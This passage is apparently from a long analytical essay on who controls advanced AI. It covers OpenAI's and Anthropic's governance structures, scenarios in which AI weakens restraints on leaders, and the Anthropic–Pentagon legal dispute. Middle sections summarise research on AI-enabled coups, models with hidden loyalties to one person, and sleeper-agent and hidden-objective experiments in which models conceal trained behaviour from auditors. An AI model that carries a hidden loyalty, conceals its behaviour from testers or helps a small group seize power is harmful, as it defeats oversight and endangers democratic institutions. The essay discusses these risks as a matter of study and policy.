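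But the directors couldn't make anyone work for them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so it could have carried on much of the work with the same people. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and was unlikely to survive without Altman. He was back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

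The board had all the formal power but lost for much the same reason that a ruler loses when his soldiers stay in barracks. It had also prepared badly. The directors told the staff almost nothing about what Altman had done. Helen Toner, one of the four, said months later that he had withheld information from them for years, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. More of the staff might have listened if the board had said so on the first day. I doubt that would have been enough, because the employees would still have had to choose between backing the board's judgment and protecting a large part of their savings.

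### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business and become a rich but ordinary charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to object. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

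The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It will also have the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and staff and other investors received the rest. Investors' returns are no longer capped. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

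The attorneys general attached conditions, of which these matter most for control:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- When the company's directors decide about safety and security, they may consider only the mission.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of that board.
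- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is unusually strict. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* confirms that OpenAI wrote it into the company's certificate of incorporation, so a director who refuses to release a dangerous model does not have to justify the lost revenue to shareholders.

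The weak point is that the people who apply these rules are mostly the people the rules are supposed to restrain. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's value that is harder for its directors to ignore than the old nonprofit's was. Each $100 billion added to the company's value makes the foundation about $26 billion richer. The non-distribution constraint stops the directors from keeping that money, but the chance to spend it on curing diseases may still tempt them to favor the company's growth.

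Musk tried to undo the change in court. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he paid for. In May 2026 a jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, so no court decided whether turning a charity's research into a business worth hundreds of billions broke a promise to its donors. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he would have gained from OpenAI's defeat whether or not he was right.

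### What the safety committee can stop

The foundation's safety committee can review OpenAI's safety practices and require extra safeguards. It can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it.

Whatever its faults, the committee has not excluded people who might say no. One member is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In lectures in late 2026, speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk of AI systems overpowering human institutions within three years, and argued that development may need to slow down.

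The committee might succeed where the 2023 board failed, because it would be asking for less. If it delayed a model by three months, employees would still have their jobs, their chief executive and most of the value of their shares, so few would resign. But if it ordered a two-year halt to training new models, staff and investors would have about as much to lose as they did in 2023, and the directors who would have to enforce the order are people they have found acceptable.

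The committee's explicit power to halt concerns releases, not internal use. It also depends on the company to learn how unreleased models behave.

OpenAI did scrap a planned release in September 2026 over security concerns, as CNA mentions. That is encouraging, but the company made the decision itself, so it doesn't show what would happen if the committee objected and Altman wanted to go ahead. The conditions may not be permanent, either. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 terms if those terms got in the way of a stock market listing at a good price.

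### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, before Altman's dismissal, and never put a charity in charge of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a status that on its own gives outsiders little power to enforce its public purpose. CNA notes that no law requires an independent audit of whether such a company serves its purpose. It also notes that only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue over it, which leaves investors best placed to enforce that purpose.

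Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* admits that the company's legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. So in 2023 Anthropic created a trust and gave it a special class of shares that can elect directors but earns nothing (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, which is an advantage over OpenAI's foundation. Anthropic picked the first trustees, including Christiano. Trustees serve for one year, elect their successors as the board of a typical charity does, and are not accountable to any voters.

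By 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaking ties. For at least five months, then, the trust lacked the majority it could have had by filling the seat.

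NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei itself. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. After Altman's dismissal, worried clients and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and according to TIME he told them it couldn't. He may have meant only that Anthropic would avoid the chaos. But investors and the public want opposite things, since a trust that could never get a chief executive removed would be useless in the situation it exists for.

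It has long been unclear who can overrule the trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026 loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic should publish that agreement if it wants people to have confidence in the trust as a safeguard.

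### What the listing changed

Anthropic filed the public documents for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares were trading by 27 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main document, sets out five kinds of share:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
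| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with other companies that founders control. Anthropic's founders are more secure than Zuckerberg in one respect. He would lose his majority if he sold enough of his Meta shares. The Anthropic founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, so they could sell everything and still outvote the public, and new shares can't dilute their votes (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* relays the company's own warning about this).

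The founders decide by majority how to vote their single F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), written by a lawyer, notes that if the founders can't agree, the share follows the votes of everyone else, which is a sensible fallback. It also compares seven drafts and shows that the first had no founders' share. Anthropic added it while preparing to sell stock, and set no date for it to end.

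The blogger Zvi read the whole filing and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust could stop Anthropic even if its outside investors objected, and perhaps if the chief executive alone did, but not if the founders and employees objected together. That would be a large change from June, when Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

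Anthropic would reply that the founders guard the mission too, and the filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it. Perhaps they are, since they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and left OpenAI partly over safety. But two of the seven are the chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, who is the president. The trust makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Jefferson's point about honest errors applies even if the founders are sincere.

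The founders also have reason to care about the share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of them, worth roughly $22 billion at late November prices. After giving away 80%, each would still have more than $4 billion. The staff have a similar interest on a smaller scale. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, disclosed in *Form 4* (2026) that on 27 November he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each, then sold them for about $75 million. The employees' special votes may be a little more independent, since Zvi finds that they are almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity.

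Outside investors can have leverage over a company even without votes. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which a long delay might cause Anthropic to miss, according to contracts examined in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to figures Zvi quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford to hold back a model for some months. A trust that wanted to stop the company for several years would have to explain how to pay for the pause.

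If most of the founders leave and the F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. Zvi thinks the trust will then run the company. In his view, the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also expects the founders to still be in control after the arrival of the systems that Anthropic set up the trust to deal with.

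## How advanced AI weakens the restraints on every institution

Leaders need many people to do anything large, and they are restrained because some of those people may refuse. OpenAI's board lost its fight with Sam Altman in 2023 because the company could not run without its staff. The men who tried to seize power in Moscow in 1991 failed partly because they couldn't count on their soldiers. A strike works only if the employer can't get the work done some other way. Courts and elections rely on this restraint too, since a court order or a lost election removes a leader only if officials and soldiers act on it. Advanced AI could do most of the work these people do now, so a leader who controlled it could manage with far fewer of them.

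### How many people a plot needs

Suppose, for illustration, that a plot to cancel an election needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing to help or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does either is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, each just as likely to refuse or expose it, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%.

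Real people don't decide independently. Officers hear the same rumours and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half the time the plot looks likely to win, and each person then has a 1% chance of objecting. The other half of the time it looks doomed, and each has a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but there is now about an 18% chance that nobody in a plot of 100 people objects. For a plot of five, the chance hardly changes. Shrinking the plot from 100 people to five still helps the plotters, but it multiplies their chances by about four instead of 130.

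Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, because they tend to respond alike to the same order. If the model has a 5% chance of refusing, a hundred copies restrain a ruler no better than a single officer would. The table gives the chance that nobody refuses or exposes the plot:

| Who takes part | 100 participants | 5 participants |
|---|---|---|
| People who decide independently | 0.6% | 77% |
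| People who share a mood | 18% | 79% |
| Copies of one model that all respond alike | 95% | 95% |

The same uniformity could also defeat a plotter. If a developer trained the model to have a 99% chance of refusing to join a plot, a hundred copies would all go along with it only 1% of the time. That is a much better restraint than a hundred officers who decide by watching one another, so much depends on who trains the model and what they train it to refuse.

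### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and private access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize power by using AI to do the work that used to need many human supporters. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 despite the need for such supporters. But coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. Davidson and his colleagues think advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways.

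The most open way to weaken the restraints on an institution is to give an office-holder a workforce of AI systems that obey him. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival power is rising. The president, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. The supplier trains them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Nobody needs to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. The president may discover only later that some of them will carry out an illegal order.

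A better rule is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and a machine left to decide for itself may decide badly. Engineers could train it to defer to the supreme court, but Forethought warns that this could let the court seize power. If a court declared itself the government today, soldiers would ignore it, whereas perfectly deferential robots would put it in power. Jefferson worried about giving judges the last word, and these judges would also control an army.

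An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, a disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated users. Davidson and his colleagues compare such a system to a spy. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, though an official or a foreign government might also be behind it. The risk grows as AI takes over AI development, because fewer employees would be able to notice. A hidden loyalty also matters more in a widely used model, since a single compromised model could end up in many ministries at once.

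Finally, a few people could have private access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers, and a government may merge them for security reasons. A developer may also restrict a dangerous model to a handful of staff, but a chief executive can demand an exception in the name of productivity, and a head of state can demand one on grounds of national security. Private access would also make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because outside auditors would have weaker tools than the company they were auditing.

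Forethought gives no probabilities for these scenarios. All three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper came out, and the first two also require armies and governments to use it widely. Armies are cautious about buying new technology, but past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so the danger could begin long before machines replace all soldiers.

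### A slower route with no plot

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states stay roughly in line with what people want for two reasons. People act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and institutions cannot function without people. Firms need workers, whose wages then make them customers, and states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. About 60% of American national output goes to pay for labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Every modern society has depended on people in this way, so it is easy to overlook how much this dependence keeps institutions in line with what people want.

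Suppose a firm replaces its accountants with AI because competitors that have already done so are undercutting it. Other firms do the same with lawyers, designers and managers. Wages shrink as a share of income, and so do the taxes people pay on them. The state built schools partly because it needed skilled workers and capable soldiers, and now it has less reason to. Ministers ask AI systems to draft their laws because the drafts are better than the civil service's, and after some years few people in the ministry could tell if the drafts were no longer better. Everyone has behaved sensibly, and anyone who refused would have lost business or fallen behind a rival country.

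Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem rather than solve it, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. That might still be much better than no income at all, but citizens would have to rely heavily on the next election being fair.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Much depends on that assumption. If AI learns to do 90% of a hospital's work and then stalls, the hospital still can't open without the people who do the other 10%, and threatening to walk out may give them more leverage than before. Even in a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. People may therefore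 have the most bargaining power just before they lose it, and good wages in the meantime would be poor evidence that the worry was mistaken.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

States that live on oil revenue are the closest real example of states that don't need their citizens' work. A king who pays his army with oil money can keep taxes low, buy off powerful families and ignore everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI profits to gradually start behaving the same way, and Forethought makes the same comparison in a paragraph. Neither tests the comparison, but political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil has this effect.

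Michael Ross started much of the modern debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, and the pattern extended beyond the Middle East. He also found signs that oil governments taxed less and spent more on their security forces. But countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, which makes its effect hard to isolate in such comparisons.

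Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following each country over time, in some cases from 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more so, as its oil income grows. They found no such effect, and some of their tests suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm does appear in the same data from about 1980 onwards. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit, and that money reached the rulers only after governments nationalised their oil industries. This fits the theory well, though it's easier to find an effect in part of the data than in all of it.

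Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in a 2015 study that oil income helped dictatorships survive, mainly by protecting them from rival groups that wanted to set up dictatorships of their own. It did much less to prevent a change to democracy.

Oil money probably helps some autocrats keep power, but there is little sign that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and is still one. This suggests that the effect of AI money would depend heavily on a country's institutions when the money arrives.

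The comparison with oil states may still understate the danger. Oil states need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. They also need workers, though in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates most workers are foreigners who can't vote and whom the government can send home. AI could give a government both workers and security forces with even less leverage than those foreign workers have.

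### What each institution would lose

A government would lose the people who might refuse its orders. The tax chief Johnnie Walters could lock Nixon's list in a safe, but an AI system that selected taxpayers for audit would do whatever its instructions and training led it to do. Governments also have many legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a tax office could examine every return filed by the president's critics without breaking any law, and the critics would have trouble proving that it had singled them out.

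Companies would have less to fear from their employees, who today can expose fraud or threaten to resign. A developer whose AI systems did most of the research might need only a few dozen people, chosen partly for their loyalty. Other employees could still resign, but the company would not need to persuade them to return, and they would know much less about what it was doing.

Unions would lose the strike as a source of leverage wherever AI can do the strikers' work, though this would happen in some jobs sooner than others. A studio could replace voice actors before a hospital could replace nurses, because nursing also requires physical work. Poland's government would have had little reason to negotiate with Solidarity if machines had run the shipyards.

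At a nonprofit, the first restraint to weaken may be the board's ability to understand what it oversees. Directors usually work part-time, so if AI systems make thousands of decisions a day, the directors will read a summary, which an AI system may also have written. They can ask another AI system to check the summary, but a system from the same developer may have the same faults. Company boards and parliamentary committees would have this problem too. Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight bodies to keep meeting and voting after they lose real control, so the loss could be hard to see from outside.

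### What AI systems have done so far

Of these changes, AI's growing ability to work alone has the most evidence. In early 2026, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib) cited AI's ability to complete software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. A few months later, METR put the length of task that one model completes half the time at 16 hours or more, though it considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours. Private access also exists to some extent, since developers already keep some models for internal use or for selected customers.

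Experiments have shown that a model can conceal what its makers trained it to do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data. Researchers planted the behaviours in both experiments, and neither involved loyalty to a person. There is no public evidence of a hidden loyalty in any model that people use.

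Replacing soldiers is much further off. Armed drones are common in current wars, but people still build, load and mostly fly them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and might cost less than $1 with mass production, but acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. No large democracy is close to funding itself from AI revenue either. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue still comes from taxes on people's incomes and wages.

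### If AI markets stay competitive

If many companies sell similar AI, power might stay spread out without anyone intervening. Economists disagree about how likely that is. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than two could. Railways are the classic case, because laying track is expensive and carrying one more passenger costs almost nothing. Training a model is likewise expensive, and answering one more question is cheap.

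Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that models keep getting cheaper to train. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, not counting the cost of earlier research. By one estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. So a company that spends heavily on the best model can charge high prices only briefly before others offer something as good, often for free.

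Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having many users gives a company a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which depends more on good engineers than on customer data. Customers also have different tastes, so several developers can survive even if one is better on average.

This is a strong argument about prices, and the record so far supports it, but it is a weaker reason to stop worrying about power. Goldstein and Salib discuss only models and take no position on who will dominate chips and cloud computing. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes monopolies or near-monopolies in those markets. In the future that Goldstein and Salib sketch as an example, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, earn profits of only about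 1%, and are still "immensely powerful".

By one estimate, cheaper competitors run about six months behind the leaders. That gap hardly matters to someone buying an AI bookkeeper, but it might decide whether an attacker can break into an army's computers before the defenders catch up. Suppose AI's ability on some measure doubles every four months. A six-month lead then makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable as its followers. If AI began to do AI research and ability doubled every month instead, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. These doubling times are invented, but they show how followers could stay six months behind while the gap in capability grew much larger.

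Competition between sellers also does little to restrain a buyer. A president who wants obedient AI officials can get them from any of four companies, and if one refuses, the other three have a reason to accept. On the slower route, competition makes matters worse because it pushes each firm to replace its staff.

But competition weakens the comparison with oil. Oil makes governments rich because it sells for far more than it costs to pump. In Goldstein and Salib's example, the four companies together earn about $400 billion in a world economy of $672 trillion, far too little to run the world's governments. A state that wanted to do without its people's taxes would have to get the money elsewhere, perhaps from chip owners or businesses that use AI.

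### Watchdogs and voters

AI could also help people hold institutions to account. Software that read every set of accounts could help the few officials who oversee charities, and could catch corporate fraud that now goes unnoticed. In Brazil, volunteers have used a program called Rosie since 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. It can pick out a strange restaurant bill from thousands, which nobody would do by hand, but somebody still has to make the politician repay the money.

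The people a watchdog investigates will have AI too, and theirs may be better. They also control the records. An auditor with excellent software but no access to the company's accounts is in much the same position as the team that failed to find the hidden aim in Marks and colleagues' experiment.

Voters may have more to gain. They could ask an AI system what a 900-page bill would do to their pension and get a decent answer in a minute, which no newspaper can offer each of its readers. They would have to trust the developer that trained the system, but a competitive market helps here, because they could protect themselves somewhat by asking a competitor's model as well.

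Arbel and colleagues answer fears of gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, and so to regulate AI, keep it out of critical sectors, and tax and redistribute the wealth it creates. Democracies can already do all of this. But most of the world's people live in autocracies, where this answer offers little, and even in a democracy a law restrains a president only if officials and soldiers are willing to enforce it against him. If machines are to replace those officials and soldiers, voters need to decide whose orders the machines will follow before the government stops needing people to carry out its orders.

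## Companies and governments as holders of advanced AI

Whoever trains an AI model decides what it will refuse to do. For the most capable models, private companies now make that decision. Some people would prefer a national project, in which a government directs or owns the development of the most advanced AI. In the United States, the public can't vote out company executives, but a national project would give power over AI to officials who already command an army. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours analysis of power concentration, some people who mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power worry most about the head of an AI company, and others about a head of state.

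### The case for private developers

Like most companies, a private AI developer has competitors, has no lawful army and is subject to a government. A national project could replace several developers with one, and the government that is supposed to police that developer would control it.

Private ownership also lets people outside the government refuse to help it. A president who wants AI to read every citizen's messages has to find a company willing to supply it, whereas he could order the director of a national project to do it and dismiss her if she refused.

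Each of these advantages has limits. Rivalry makes it expensive for a company to hold back a model for safety testing. A company's lack of an army is less of a safeguard if its systems can break into anyone's computers. The state can restrain a company only while officials understand what it is doing and are willing to act. If the person in charge is reckless, the public can't remove him, and at Meta and Anthropic, outside shareholders can't either.

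### The case for a national project

In a democracy, voters can remove the politicians who direct a national AI project. The project would have no investors waiting for a return, so it could spend a year testing a model without going bankrupt. It would have no domestic competitor to race against. A government can also guard a model's weights with security clearances, isolated networks and soldiers, which matters if foreign spies are trying to steal them.

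In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as generally capable as people. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, thought such ideas were gaining influence in American politics but had not yet changed policy much.

The original Manhattan Project supports both sides. It produced a bomb in about three years, and after the war Congress put atomic weapons under a civilian commission. But during the war, hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, asked about the secret plants in 1943 and stopped when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy kept nearly all of Congress uninformed, but it did not stop Soviet agents, who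 by then had been passing secrets from the project to Moscow for some time.

Elections can't do much to control a project that voters don't know about. Officials without a profit motive also still have other motives. A minister may want to win the next election, and a general may want a weapon before the enemy has it.

### Why a state race could endanger democracy

Katzke and Futerman make the most developed argument against a national project meant to beat a rival state. They discuss artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. People who want the United States to race for it assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing a mistake.

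Superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for others to catch up and could defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now stops nuclear powers from attacking one another. If China expected an American project to defeat deterrence, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. If the AI improved so quickly, its makers would also have little time to learn how to control it.

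If the project succeeds anyway, without a war and with the AI under control, the people who control it will have a system that can overpower another superpower's armed forces. Congress, the courts and American voters are much weaker than the Chinese army, so they could not stop those people either. A race also encourages speed and secrecy, which would keep the public from influencing the project while there was still time.

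This is a good argument, but it relies on the same assumptions as the case for racing. If AI improves gradually and spreads through many countries' economies, no state gets such an advantage, which weakens both the case for racing and this reason to fear the winner. The argument also applies to companies, since a firm that built such a system first would have the same power over Congress and the courts and would not be accountable to voters.

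Supporters of a race could reply that a damaged American democracy is still better than Chinese domination, and that China won't hold back. Whether that reply works depends on how a government ranks the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state values them like this:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is therefore better if p is more than one half. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather not race but will if it expects the other to.

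Suppose instead that winning the race alone is worth 5 rather than 3. Racing is then worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p, so both sides race whatever they expect of each other. This is the better-known prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is about whether a state that won alone would be better or worse off than if nobody had raced. Katzke and Futerman think it would be worse off, because it would still risk losing control of the AI or losing its own democracy. Someone who thinks those risks are small will still see a prisoner's dilemma. If the risks are large, governments would do better to raise p, for example by inspecting each other's data centres or sharing control of the technology.

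### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department has tested some of these arguments in court. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The terms for the department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person approving each decision. In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

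Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department's best argument was that an elected government should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that the military can't be certain what it will be able to do if a vital supplier keeps a say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, the department had reason to worry, because an officer under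 attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the government's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

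More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the changeover. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering email. The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo from the day before. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

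Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had used two separate laws. It therefore sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What the law counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
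| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Designation in force in late November | No | Yes |

Lin had already blocked the measures temporarily in March. DW reported then that she accepted that the government could stop using Claude but thought it was probably punishing Anthropic for speaking out. In August she ruled that the government had violated the company's freedom of speech and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The department had originally claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but it backed away from this because Anthropic can't reach a model once it runs on military systems and can't see what soldiers ask it. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

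In Washington, the appeals court held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product. The article warns that, by the same reasoning, the government could label a software company a risk for being able to send updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Trump nominated both judges in the majority, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, was nominated by an earlier Republican president and thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive conduct.

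The two courts gave conflicting accounts of the government's motive, but each explains part of what happened. Contract terms probably caused the break, since Hegseth's deadline concerned them and the department had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public campaigning for AI safety. But a disagreement over terms would only explain ending the contract, not why Hegseth told army suppliers to stop dealing with the company altogether or why Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The penalty probably went that far because the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

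The appeals judges were right that training gives a developer power over its customers. Amodei can't switch Claude off mid-battle, but his engineers decide what the next version will refuse. The department tests each new version before using it, though experiments have shown that testers can miss behaviour a model's makers deliberately hid. But this is a reason to watch every developer, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no more dangerous than other AI models whose inner workings are equally hard to inspect.

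In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former security officials supported the request, objecting in a brief that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

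In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because, since 2018, it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The ban covers work for the defence department but not for the rest of the government. It has not crippled Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November (the date is from Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

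### Who checked whom

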